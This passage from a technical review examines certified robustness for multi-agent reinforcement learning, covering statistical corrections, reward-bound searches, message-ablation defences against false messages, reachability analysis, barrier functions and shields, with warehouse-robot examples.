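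$$IF^n = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'} \mathbb{P}(\tilde\pi^n = a')\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{a}^{-n}, a')\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the team's estimated value, $\mathbf{a}$ is the joint action, and $\mathbf{a}^{-n}$ is the actions of the other agents. The sum is the average value when agent $n$ acts as it does under noise and the others keep their actions fixed. Suppose the joint action is worth 1.5 if the southern robot waits and −8 if it goes, and that it goes on 20% of the noisy samples. The average is then −0.4, and the southern robot's factor is 1.9. A robot parked in a corner, whose action makes no difference, has a factor of 0.

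The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then sorts the $m$ adjusted p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and accepts the first $k$. With four agents and $\alpha = 0.01$, the thresholds are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01. If the values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, three agents pass. A Bonferroni correction, which uses the threshold $\alpha/m = 0.0025$ for every agent, would pass only one.

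### Whether the error guarantee survives

Multiplying a p-value by an importance factor removes the meaning the procedure relies on. With a factor of 0.1, a p-value of 0.08 becomes 0.008 and can pass at $\alpha = 0.01$, although evidence that weak would arise by chance in up to 8% of cases. The factor also depends on the unit of reward. If engineers count rewards in tenths of a point, every factor becomes ten times larger and some agents may fail the test, even though the robots are the same. When the factor is zero or negative, the agent passes regardless of the vote.

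Some tests can validly be more lenient than others. If agent $n$ has the threshold $w_n\alpha/N$, and the weights $w_n$ average 1 and don't depend on the samples, the error probabilities still add up to at most $\alpha$. The importance factors meet neither condition, because their average isn't fixed and they come from the same noisy samples as the p-values.

The correction also applies to the test of whether an action has more than half of the vote, whereas the radius depends on confidence bounds for $p_A$ and $p_B$. Mu and colleagues mention lowering $\alpha$ to $\alpha/N$, which would cover all the agents at one step if applied to those bounds. But their algorithm for the state radius doesn't specify such a correction, and it wouldn't cover all the steps of a run.

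The minimum excludes agents that fail the test. If the western robot's vote is nearly tied, it gets a radius of zero, and the algorithm reports the southern robot's radius as the radius for the state. The method's theorem covers only the agents that passed. A reader who sees a single positive radius could easily assume that it covers the whole team, but the excluded robot may be the one that causes the collision.

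Even a correct Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would offer the wrong kind of protection here, because it controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted results that are false. That is useful to a geneticist who screens thousands of genes and checks the promising ones afterwards, but nobody rechecks the certificates at a crossing. A 1% rate among 2,000 certificates still allows about 20 false ones. An operator would rather limit the probability that any certificate is false, as the Bonferroni correction does.

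Mu and colleagues consider that kind of correction too conservative, but with smoothing it reduces the radius very little. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and 10,000 unanimous samples, the lower bound on the winner's share is $\alpha^{1/10{,}000}$, and the radius is $\sigma$ times $\Phi^{-1}$ of that bound.

| | One test | 2,000 tests with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| Error probability per test | 0.01 | 0.000005 |
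| Lower bound on the share | 0.9995 | 0.9988 |
| Certified radius | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Raising the number of samples per vote from 10,000 to about 26,500 would restore the original radius. The radius also shrinks only slightly when the vote is divided, falling from about 0.081 to 0.078 if 80% of the samples agree. To pass the majority test, an action needs about 52.2% of the samples instead of 51.2%. The more permissive procedure therefore helps only agents whose votes are almost tied, and those agents would have tiny radii anyway.

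### The search for the worst team reward

To certify the team's total reward, Mu and colleagues use a tree search like CROP's. At each state, an agent that passes the test keeps its most frequent action. An agent that fails may also take its second most frequent action, and the search follows every combination. If four agents fail at one step, there are 16 joint actions to follow, and three such steps produce 4,096 runs. The search returns the lowest reward and the smallest radius it finds.

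To save time, the search abandons a branch once its reward so far exceeds the lowest total already found. This works only if rewards are never negative. At the crossing, a branch might collect one point when the first robot gets across and then lose ten in a crash. If the search had already found a run that scores 0, it would drop this branch before the crash.

The search needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state and give the same result every time. It tries each joint action once, so if a wheel slips on one attempt in 20, the search will probably miss the slip and whatever follows from it. Its result applies only to the state it started from and doesn't account for errors that linger in an agent's memory.

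With three or more actions, the search can miss a branch even in a perfect simulator. For an uncertain agent, it calculates how large an error can be before the top two actions lose their combined majority of the vote. But an error could leave those two with 26% and 25% and a third action with 49%, in which case the third action would win even though the pair kept its majority. Requiring the pair to keep more than two thirds of the vote would prevent this, because one of them would then have more than a third and every other action would have less.

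Mu and colleagues tested the search on two small games, Checkers with two agents and Switch with four. They used 10,000 noise samples per vote and $\alpha = 0.01$. For comparison, they also attacked the same teams with a gradient-based method. A single reward in a table cell means that the reward was the same at all three noise levels.

| Team | Agents | Radius at $\sigma$ = 0.03, 0.06 and 0.1 | Certified reward | Reward under attack |
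|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN, Checkers | 2 | 0.0117, 0.0221, 0.0309 | 79.84 | 79.84 |
| QMIX, Checkers | 2 | 0.0144, 0.0369, 0.0384 | 19.96 | 19.96 |
| VDN, Switch | 4 | 0.0147, 0.284, 0.036 | 19.4, 14.4, 14 | 19.4, 19.4, 14.4 |
| QMIX, Switch | 4 | 0.0173, 0.0233, 0.038 | −20 | −20 |

The value 0.284 is almost certainly a misprint. With $\sigma = 0.06$, the radius can't exceed about 0.20 even if all 10,000 samples agree, and 0.0284 would fit the values on either side. The other radii lie between about 0.01 and 0.04. On the scale used for the warehouse robots, they would be 10 to 40 centimetres, shared among all of an agent's readings.

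In ten of the twelve cases the certified reward equals the reward under attack, as one would expect if errors of this size rarely change what the team does. The match suggests the bound is not too pessimistic, but it doesn't show how the teams would cope with larger errors.

The certified reward of −20 is almost no evidence that the QMIX team performs well. The VDN team scored 19.4 in the same game, so the QMIX team had probably not learned the task, and the certificate shows only that small errors won't make it do worse. Two warehouse robots that always waited would have even better certificates, because their votes would be unanimous, which gives the largest radii the method allows.

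Mu and colleagues also ran their method on a single agent playing Freeway and obtained tighter reward bounds than CROP. They attribute this partly to counting votes instead of averaging values, and partly to leaving out actions that never appeared among the samples. Leaving out actions needs some care, because an action that doesn't appear in 10,000 samples may still become possible once an error has shifted the readings. An appendix adds experiments with four and ten agents in the game Traffic Junction.

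### Bounds without a search

Later work avoids the tree. According to *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, a 2024 method called ReCePS, also by Mu and others, starts from the distribution of noisy runs without an attack. An attack can shift this distribution only by a limited statistical distance. ReCePS finds the lowest average reward over all distributions within that distance. This is a valid lower bound, but it can be pessimistic because some of those distributions may be impossible for any attacker to produce. The calculation reduces to an optimisation over two numbers, which engineers can solve with sampled runs. ReCePS also handles limits on errors other than the $\ell_2$ norm.

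The 2026 paper extends this approach to an operator who cares more about bad runs than an average does. It replaces the average of the total reward $X$ by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta X}\right], \quad \beta < 0$$

where a more negative $\beta$ gives bad runs more weight. Suppose one pair of robots scores 2 in 95% of runs and −10 in the rest, while a more cautious pair always scores 1. The first pair has the better average, 1.4 against 1. With $\beta = -0.5$, the first pair's figure falls to about −4.1 and the cautious pair's stays at 1. A certified lower bound on this figure is therefore more informative about crashes than a bound on the average, though it still doesn't rule them out.

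The paper assumes that the attacker disturbs only the first observation, which makes the calculation tractable. This is a serious restriction unless an attacker gains nothing by waiting. Kumar and colleagues proved that waiting gives no advantage in the worst case for Gaussian noise and an $\ell_2$ budget, and an $\ell_1$ budget of the same size is stricter. The assumption therefore looks harmless for the paper's experiments, which use those two norms.

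The experiments cover single agents in three small tasks: landing a simulated spacecraft, balancing a pole, and deciding when to repair a machine. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than policies trained on the average reward, even when the bound was on the average reward. The difference was especially clear against larger errors. The benefit reached a limit in the spacecraft task, where the bounds improved as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

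The machine task suggests a reason. The best policy in that task is to repair the machine once its wear passes a threshold, and a risk-averse policy sets the threshold lower. When a badly worn machine looks somewhat healthier than it is, the reading is still above the lower threshold, so the policy orders the repair. If the threshold is too low, the policy orders unnecessary repairs.

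## How can agents be protected against false messages?

A false message can be wrong by any amount, so certificates based on random noise don't cover it. Sun and colleagues instead certify their defence against a limited number of false messages.

### What the attacker may do

As before, $N$ is the number of agents. At each step, the attacker can rewrite up to $C$ of the $N-1$ messages a victim receives, where $C < (N-1)/2$. The attacker may know the victim's network, coordinate the false messages and choose different messages to rewrite at each step. The victim doesn't know which messages are false, but its own sensor readings are correct.

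Suppose the southern robot receives nine messages, one from the western robot and eight from ceiling cameras. Up to four of them may then be false. If each message consists of $d$ numbers, the attacker fully controls up to $dC$ of the robot's inputs and none of the rest. An attacker confined to a small ball around the correct reading can change every input, but only slightly.

### Voting over subsets of messages

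Sun and colleagues propose a defence called the ablated message ensemble (AME). An agent makes many decisions, each based on only a few of the messages it receives, and then combines these decisions.

At each step during training, the policy chooses an action based on $k$ randomly selected incoming messages and the robot's own history. Training involves no attacks and works with any standard learning algorithm. At deployment, the robot runs the same policy on every possible subset of $k$ messages. With nine messages and $k = 2$, this takes 36 runs per decision. If the actions are discrete, such as "go" and "wait", the robot takes the one with the most votes. If they are continuous, such as a speed and a steering angle, it takes the median of each component.

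The protection depends on how many subsets are clean (free of false messages). If two of the nine messages are false, a clean pair must come from the other seven, so $\binom{7}{2} = 21$ of the $\binom{9}{2} = 36$ pairs are clean.

| False messages out of nine | Subset size $k$ | Clean subsets | Clean majority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 70 of 126 | Yes |
| 1 | 5 | 56 of 126 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 21 of 36 | Yes |
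| 2 | 3 | 35 of 84 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 6 of 9 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 15 of 36 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 5 of 9 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 10 of 36 | No |

Larger subsets give the policy more information but are more likely to contain a false message. To withstand four false messages, the robot has to use each message separately. If one camera reports the western robot's position and another reports its speed, the network never receives both figures together, so it can't calculate when that robot will arrive. Sun and colleagues recommend the largest $k$ for which most subsets contain no false messages.

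They also suggest removing suspicious messages first. The robot runs the policy on each message alone and looks for actions far from the median. With 29 incoming messages, three of them false, the largest safe $k$ is 5. If the robot removes one false message, $k$ can rise to 8. But the detector has no guarantee. If it removes a genuine message, three of the remaining 28 are false, and only 35% of the subsets of eight contain no false messages.

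### What the theorems guarantee

For discrete actions, the guarantee depends on the number of votes $u_{\max}$ for the winning action:

$$u_{\max} > \binom{N-1}{k} - \binom{N-1-C}{k}$$

The right side is the number of subsets that contain a false message. With two false messages and $k = 2$, it equals 15, so an action with at least 16 votes must have at least one vote from a clean subset. The robot can check this condition at every step if the engineers have set $C$ high enough.

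The theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot will take the same action as it would have without an attack. Suppose the 21 clean subsets split 12 to 9 in favour of waiting. The attacker can add 15 votes to "go", which then wins by 24 to 12. The condition holds, because nine clean subsets support going.

An attacker can also make the condition fail. If the robot can also reverse, the attacker can give all 15 votes to "reverse", which then wins without a vote from any clean subset. The robot can tell that this action has no certificate, but the theorem doesn't provide a safe alternative. The attacker could do neither if all 21 clean subsets agreed, so the strength of the discrete guarantee depends on how much the genuine messages agree.

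The reward guarantee requires the vote condition at every step, and also a clean majority:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The victim's total reward under attack is then at least the lowest total that the policy could get without an attack if it acted on one random subset at each step. This is because every action under attack has the support of some genuine subset, so the policy could have produced the same run by drawing those subsets. The theorem treats the other agents' policies as fixed.

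That lowest total may be very low. Over 20 steps with 36 subsets each, there are about $10^{31}$ sequences of draws. If even one can lead to a crash, the guarantee at the crossing may be no better than −10. Sun and colleagues suggest estimating the minimum by running the policy during training, but such runs can miss rare sequences that an attacker may be able to cause.

For continuous actions, a majority of clean subsets is enough to guarantee that each component of the median action lies between the lowest and highest values that clean subsets produce. If those subsets produce speeds between 40 and 50 miles per hour, the attacker can't push the speed outside that range. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the range may contain unsafe actions. If some clean subsets produce a left turn around a pillar and others a right turn, the median may steer the agent straight at it. Taking the median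 of each component separately can also combine the high speed from one subset with the sharp turn from another.

Their reward bound for continuous actions accounts for this by subtracting a penalty from the policy's normal value $V(s)$:

$$\min_{\text{attacks}} \tilde V(s) \;\ge\; V(s) - \frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma V_{\max}\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\tilde V(s)$ is the value under attack and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible magnitude of any value. For any two actions within the clean range, $\epsilon_R$ limits the difference in immediate reward, and $\epsilon_P$ limits the total difference in the probabilities of the next state. Suppose $V_{\max} = 10$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and both limits are 0.01. The penalty is then 10.9, so a normal value of 1.4 gives a guarantee of −9.5. The bound is useful only when the clean subsets agree almost perfectly or the choice between their actions hardly matters.

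Large teams may have too many subsets to try them all, so AME can instead use a random sample of $D$ subsets. The guarantee for each action then holds only with a certain probability. For continuous actions, with nine messages, two false and $k = 2$, this probability is at least

$$\sum_{j > D/2} \frac{\binom{21}{j}\binom{15}{D-j}}{\binom{36}{D}}$$

which is the chance that most of the sampled subsets are clean. It is 58% for one subset and 66% for five. If the robot draws five new subsets at each of 20 steps, the chance of a clean majority every time is less than 0.1%. In a workshop version of their paper, Sun and colleagues criticise an earlier method from image classification because its probability of being right falls as steps accumulate. Sampling subsets gives AME the same weakness. Certainty returns only at 31 of the 36 subsets, which saves little computation.

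### How the ensemble performed

Sun and colleagues tested AME on three tasks, using $k = 2$, which gives a clean majority against up to two false messages.

| Task | Agents | Content of messages | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoodCollector | 9 | The sender's location and its distance to food | Random messages; a learned attacker |
| InventoryManager | 10 | Customer demand that the sender observed | Shuffled, swapped or flipped figures; a learned attacker |
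| Digit recognition | 9 | A learned code for the parts of an image seen so far | Random messages; a learned attacker |

The learned attacker was a reinforcement-learning policy that had access to the victim's reward and was trained to minimise it. In FoodCollector, an agent loses 0.5 points per step until it has found all its food, and another point each time it touches poison. A run lasts up to 200 steps, so an agent that never finds it all loses at least 100 points.

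AME's reward stayed close to its no-attack level when one or two messages were false. Ordinary policies and policies trained against attackers lost much of their reward, and under strong attacks they sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages. Sun and colleagues suggest that adversarial training failed because the false messages were very different from the originals and could come from any sender. AME also did better than both alternatives with three false messages, which is more than its guarantee covers. In digit recognition, it still performed well when six of the eight incoming messages were random, probably because random messages don't all support the same wrong answer.

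In the FoodCollector and InventoryManager tests, the agents' actions don't affect one another, and the researchers measured only the victim's reward. The results therefore don't show what happens when a deceived warehouse robot drives into its partner's path.

### When only one agent knows

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) report a less favourable result for AME in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*. They compared it with three other methods on three five-agent tasks, including a version of FoodCollector, and measured how many steps the teams needed to finish. AME gave some protection, but its teams were slow even without an attack. Yu and colleagues attribute the slowness to the vote, which can suppress information that only one agent has.

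Suppose a shelf at the crossing hides the western lane from every camera but one. That camera correctly reports an approaching robot, and the other eight messages contain nothing about it. The warning therefore appears in 8 of the 36 pairs. If the other 28 pairs vote "go", the southern robot goes and the two collide, although every message was true. The certificate still holds, because 28 votes are more than the 15 that two false messages could influence.

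The attacks in this comparison also went beyond AME's guarantee, which covers at most one false message when an agent receives four. Yu and colleagues altered each message with a probability of up to 0.3. At 0.3, two or more of the four messages would be false about 35% of the time. This may explain some of AME's losses under attack, but it doesn't explain why AME was slow when there was no attack.

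Yu and colleagues' method, ADMAC, checks each message against what the agent has observed and remembers. If a message directs an agent to a spot it has already searched, ADMAC gives the message less weight. ADMAC had the best overall results in their tests, but it has no certificate. Its reliability estimator was least accurate in a task where each agent knows the location of a treasure that only its teammates can collect. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that information that only one agent has is hard to check.

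This problem affects any defence that relies on messages alone. If only one camera can see the western lane, a false "clear" from it looks exactly like a true one, so a robot that acts on the true message will also act on the false one. The operator can install more cameras, since with $2C+1$ covering the lane, the true reports outnumber $C$ false ones. If the robot instead waits whenever any camera reports danger, $C+1$ cameras are enough to prevent a false "clear" from causing a collision, but one camera sending false alarms can block the crossing for as long as the attacker likes.

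The limit on false messages is also an assumption about how failures occur. Sun and colleagues consider it realistic because hardware faults usually affect a minority of channels and an attacker who altered most messages would probably be noticed. That is less convincing if all eight cameras run the same software, since one security flaw could expose them all. If false data leads the western robot to misjudge its own position, its next message will also be wrong, and must also count towards $C$ even though nobody has tampered with it. The guarantee doesn't cover a policy that remembers earlier messages, because a false one could then influence every later vote, whichever subset the policy uses.

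### Detection and later guarantees

Connected cars face the same problem when they share what their sensors detect. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, describes ROBOSAC, a defence that samples random groups of teammates and compares their combined results with the car's own perception to find a group without attackers. According to *CP-Guard* (2024), ROBOSAC needs to know in advance how likely teammates are to be malicious, which is usually unknown. AME has a similar weakness because its engineers have to choose $C$. *GLST* (2026) warns that defences in this field mostly rely on a single kind of evidence and may fail when several attackers work together to imitate normal data. AME's certificate still holds under such collusion, as long as the number of false messages stays within the limit.

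*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) tested detection on larger teams than the AME experiments did, looking for compromised agents among learned traffic-signal controllers. On a grid of 100 agents, with 10% of them acting in a coordinated attack, the detector had a 0.982 probability of rating a randomly chosen compromised agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. On a grid of 25 agents, that probability was 0.843 when the attack flipped observations. These results apply only to the attacks tested and do not guarantee protection against others.

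*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) provides a more recent guarantee for messages that agents exchange while they learn. The agents have no central trainer and share their estimates of reward with neighbours. An attacker may alter or block up to $F$ transmissions at each step. Agents forward the messages they receive, so the same message can arrive by several routes. If $F = 1$ and a robot gets a camera's message directly and through two other agents, the attacker can alter or block only one of the three copies, and the other two still match.

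If the network has enough of this redundancy, the agents' estimates and policies converge, with probability 1, to the same limits as they would without an attack. Earlier methods guaranteed only that they would end up near those limits. Engineers can also check the required redundancy in polynomial time, whereas checking the condition that many earlier methods require is coNP-complete. No known algorithm can do that efficiently for every large network.

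The proof assumes that every agent sends true messages and that only the links between agents are unreliable. If a hacked camera sends a false message, all three copies of it match. The proof also requires every agent to observe the full state and to estimate rewards with linear functions. Lee and Panagou demonstrate the method with non-linear functions in a robot formation task, but their theorem doesn't cover that case. AME requires neither the full state nor linear functions, and it tolerates false messages from a minority of senders. Lee and Panagou's method protects agents during training, but a false message can still mislead the trained policy after deployment, which is the stage AME protects.

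Protecting messages doesn't help if the attacker controls what an agent does. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) studies an unknown, fixed group of agents that can see the team's planned joint action and replace their own parts of it before the team acts. At the crossing, the western robot could truthfully report its position and its plan to wait, and an attacker could then make it go, even though all nine messages the southern robot received were accurate.

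## Can collisions be ruled out over a whole run?

A robot can make a certified decision at every step and still crash. Suppose the southern robot approaches the warehouse crossing at 2 metres per second. It can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. Its network outputs "go" when the crossing is more than 1.5 metres away and "wait" when it is closer. A solver can prove that small sensor errors never change the output, except very close to that threshold. These certificates are all correct, but the robot starts braking 1.5 metres from the crossing and stops half a metre inside it.

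Small deviations within the certified limits can also add up over a run, so engineers have to analyse the network together with the motion it causes to rule out collisions. They can compute which states the robots may reach, find a function to prove that the robots never leave a safe set, or add a component that overrides dangerous actions.

### Reachability

Forward reachability analysis begins with every state in which a run may start. It bounds the actions the network can output in those states, computes every state that may follow, and repeats this from the new set. If none of these sets contains a collision, no run of that length can end in one.

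Suppose two robots approach each other head-on with a gap of 5 to 6 metres. Under their networks' control, the gap shrinks by 0.5 metres in the next step if it is 5 metres, and by 1 metre if it is 6. The true range after that step is 4.5 to 5 metres. An analysis that bounds gap and speed separately gives 4 to 5.5 metres, which is wider than the starting range even though the true range has narrowed. Marzari and colleagues note that such overestimates increase with the length of the run. Splitting the starting set into smaller parts helps but takes more computation.

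Collisions are also hard to rule out when agents avoid each other. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) tested a network that steers one agent around a stationary one. The forward analysis could not exclude a collision, although no simulated run ended in one, because the agent may pass on either side and a convex set that contains both routes also contains the space between them.

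Their own method, ReBAR, works backwards from the collision. It describes a pair of agents by the position $p$ of one relative to the other, so a collision at any point on the floor looks the same. The collision set $C$ is a square around zero. ReBAR then looks for the backprojection set, which contains every relative position from which the two policies could bring the pair into $C$ at the next step:

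$$P = \{\, p_t : p_{t+1} \in C \text{ under both policies} \,\}$$

This set can have a complicated shape, so ReBAR encloses it in a polygon. For each side of the polygon, a mixed-integer solver finds how far $P$ extends in that direction. The solver needs one yes-or-no variable for each ReLU that may be active or inactive, as in the exact search described earlier. If the polygon lies inside $C$, the pair can collide only if it has already collided, so by induction, agents that start apart never collide.

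A one-dimensional case shows how the proof works and how sensor errors can break it. Count any gap $g$ of 1 metre or less as a collision, and suppose that the robots close half of the remaining distance at each step. The next gap is

$$g' = g - 0.5(g - 1) = 0.5g + 0.5$$

which is 1 or less only if $g$ already was, so the proof succeeds. Now suppose the robots may overestimate the gap by 0.2 metres. They close up to 0.1 metres more per step, and any gap up to 1.2 metres can lead to a collision. The dangerous set extends beyond the collision set, so the proof fails. Engineers can still treat 1.2 metres as the new boundary and step back again. A gap above 1.6 metres rules out a collision for two steps, and one above 2.4 metres for three.

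Dong and colleagues trained two networks on a million examples to imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, an established collision-avoidance algorithm. With errors of up to 0.5 metres in each coordinate, the pair could not be proved collision-free. The dangerous positions lay where the agents' routes to their goals crossed. The polygon enclosed all the dangerous positions found in two million simulated samples. It also enclosed other positions, which may be rare dangerous ones that sampling missed, or safe ones included only because the polygon overestimates the dangerous area.

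The backward analysis took 11.2 seconds on average. The agents can then use the polygon during operation to check, in 1.4 milliseconds, whether a collision is possible at the next step. This check gives a warning but doesn't provide a safe action.

For larger teams, ReBAR checks every pair separately. This is enough because any collision between agents involves at least one pair. Dong and colleagues ran the analysis on teams of two to ten agents, each with a network of 40 hidden units, and it took 201 to 322 seconds per pair. Ten agents form 45 pairs, which would take about four hours to check one after another, or just over five minutes in parallel. The agents had not been trained to avoid each other, so the experiment did not prove that a team of ten was safe.

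The proof also requires that the agents stay within the range of positions and speeds that the solver considered. Momentum makes the proof harder to obtain because the polygon includes only relative positions, not speeds. The polygon therefore has to include any position just outside the collision set where two agents could be moving too fast to stop in one step, even if they are standing still.

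An older method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, computes the states from which a robot could stay safe if it acted as well as possible against the worst disturbances. Garg and colleagues report that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so researchers apply the method to pairs of robots. When the pairwise results are used to choose actions, the guarantee doesn't extend to the full team. A robot in a narrow aisle can avoid the robot ahead by reversing and the robot behind by advancing, but it can't do both. ReBAR doesn't have this problem because it is used to check the actions the policies actually take.

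### Barrier functions

A barrier function makes it unnecessary to compute sets of future states. It assigns each state a number $h$, which is negative in every collision state and at least zero in a chosen safe set. The robots stay in the safe set if

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The value of $h$ may fall while the robots are well inside the safe set, but it has to fall more slowly as they approach the edge. At the edge itself, it can't fall at all.

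Suppose two robots move towards each other along a line and have to keep at least 1 metre apart. Let $h = g - 1$, where $g$ is the gap, and let $\alpha(h) = kh$. Since the gap shrinks at the closing speed $v$, the condition becomes

$$v \le k(g - 1)$$

With $k = 1$ per second, the robots may approach each other at up to 4 metres per second when they are 5 metres apart, 1 metre per second at 2 metres, and 10 centimetres per second at 1.1 metres. Integrating the condition gives $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-kt}$, which never reaches zero.

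A safety filter can apply this limit to any policy. It replaces the actions $u_{\text{nom}}$ that the policy proposes with the closest permitted ones:

$$\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

If the robots are 2 metres apart and each is about to move towards the other at 0.8 metres per second, the gap would shrink at 1.6 metres per second. That is above the limit of 1, so the filter slows each robot to 0.5.

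This solution assumes that both robots obey the filter. Garg and colleagues describe versions with other assumptions about the partner. If the western robot keeps moving at 0.8, the southern robot has to slow to 0.2. If the western robot might move at 1.5, the southern robot has to reverse at 0.5.

Robots need an extra margin for sensor errors. If they may overestimate the gap by half a metre, they have to subtract half a metre from every measurement, so a measured gap of 2 metres allows a closing speed of only 0.5. Without this margin, the barrier proof holds only when the readings are correct.

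The example also assumes that the robots can change speed instantly. Suppose their brakes can together reduce the closing speed by only 1 metre per second squared. At a gap of 5 metres, the rule still permits 4 metres per second, from which they need 8 metres to stop, and they have 4. A valid barrier function has to take account of speed, as in

$$h = g - 1 - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $a$ is the combined braking rate. The last term is the stopping distance, and the limit at 5 metres drops to about 2.8 metres per second.

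The theory also assumes continuous control, but a controller that decides five times per second holds each speed for 0.2 seconds. With $k = 10$, it may close a 2-metre gap at 10 metres per second, and would cover the whole gap before its next decision.

Engineers can write down suitable barrier functions for simple vehicles. This is much harder when acceleration is limited or the dynamics are more complicated, so researchers began to train neural networks as barrier functions.

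### Learned barrier functions

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, gave each agent its own function $h_i(s_i, o_i)$, which depends on the agent's state $s_i$ and on its observation $o_i$ of nearby agents. The main condition is

$$\nabla_{s_i} h_i \cdot \dot s_i + \nabla_{o_i} h_i \cdot \dot o_i + \alpha(h_i) \ge 0$$

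where a dot marks a rate of change. The first term is the effect of the agent's own motion and the second that of its neighbours' motion. If every agent starts with $h_i \ge 0$ and satisfies the condition at all times, no two agents ever come too close. Qin and colleagues compare the condition to a contract, since each agent's safety depends on its neighbours also keeping to it.

The method trains the barrier function and the policy together. The training loss penalises a negative $h_i$ in starting states, a positive $h_i$ in dangerous ones, and any violation of the main condition. The training algorithm estimates how fast $h_i$ changes by comparing its values at successive time steps. If the learned policy would violate the condition during operation, a refinement step adjusts its action.

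Qin and colleagues trained with 8 agents, then copied the trained networks to test with up to 1,024. The safety rate in the table is the share of time that an agent spends at a safe distance from the others, averaged over agents. Maze and Tunnel are simulated drone tasks.

| Agents | Maze, with refinement | Maze, without | Tunnel, with refinement | Tunnel, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.92% |
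| 32 | 99.87% | 98.69% | 99.88% | 98.66% |
| 1,024 | 99.56% | 97.41% | 99.46% | 97.27% |

At a rate of 99.56%, four or five of 1,024 drones are too close to another drone at a typical moment. Without refinement, about 26 would be too close. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee complete safety, because the conditions may fail in states that training did not sample.

The paper also derives a bound on the probability that a new run violates the conditions. The bound tightens as the number of training runs grows, but it holds only for new runs from the same distribution as the training runs. It doesn't cover the most striking results, which come from runs with 1,024 drones, because the training runs had only 8.

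Graph control barrier functions address the change in team size. They treat agents as nodes of a graph and connect those within sensing range. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) proved safety for a fixed number of agents. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to teams of any size. If a valid function exists and every agent's actions satisfy its condition, the same function guarantees safety for 8 agents or 1,000.

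The proof has to account for neighbours entering and leaving sensing range. If a robot entered and $h$ suddenly dropped below zero, the condition on $h$'s rate of change would be useless. The theorem therefore requires a neighbour's influence to fade smoothly to zero at the edge of the range. GCBF+ uses a network that weights neighbours by importance. In the experiments, these weights approached zero at the edge without being trained to, but the GCBF+ paper does not prove that they always will.

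Training also has to identify states in which a crash is unavoidable, such as when a robot is moving too fast to stop. GCBF+ runs the current policy forward, usually for 32 steps. It labels a state as safe if no collision follows and as unsafe if the agents are already colliding, and leaves the rest unlabelled. When Zhang and colleagues shortened this look-ahead to 4 steps, the safety rate dropped.

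They trained with 8 agents and 8 obstacles. In two tasks with simple vehicle dynamics, more than 98% of the agents reached their goals without a collision, even with 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles. At that size, up to about 20 agents could have crashed or never arrived. The measure is stricter than the one Qin and colleagues used, because an agent that collides even once counts as a failure for the whole run. In harder tasks with more realistic vehicles, the success rate was above 55%, compared with less than 10% for the 2023 version.

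Some of the failures were deadlocks. Fewer agents reached their goals as crowding increased, because GCBF+ relies on a simple navigation controller that can't resolve deadlocks. A MARL method called InforMARL kept almost all agents moving to their goals but had many more collisions. Choosing $\alpha$ involves a similar trade-off, since very small values made the agents too cautious to reach their goals and very large ones let them approach danger too fast.

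None of these networks has been proved to be a valid barrier function. The theorems assume that $h$ is valid, but training only makes the conditions for validity hold on sampled states. If the conditions fail in one small region, a robot can leave the safe set there, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about the rest of the run. The success rates are therefore empirical results for a simulated team, like the test results discussed earlier, even though the papers call the functions certificates.

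To turn a trained function into a proof, a verifier has to show that no state satisfies both

$$h(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} < -\alpha(h)$$

and that no collision state has $h(x) \ge 0$. These queries resemble those for a single decision, but they also involve the network's derivatives and the equations of motion. Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates move the burden of verification without removing it.

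The number of inputs is a serious obstacle. Qin and colleagues describe a drone by eight numbers, so a function of the states of a drone and five neighbours has 48 inputs. The learned safety certificates in the 2026 verification competition had at most six. In 2023, Garg and colleagues reported that nobody had applied neural network verifiers to barrier functions for multi-agent systems.

Work on the verification problem includes *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) and *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025). Other papers develop new certificates for teams. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) again derives a team's safety from the safety of each agent's neighbourhood, and *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) addresses reaching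 a goal as well as avoiding danger.

### Shields

A shield checks each action that the policy proposes and replaces any that could lead to a collision. Engineers build it independently of the policy, so its guarantee holds however badly the policy performs, including during training. Garg and colleagues compare the methods and credit shields with guarantees in both theory and practice, but learned certificates with guarantees only in theory.

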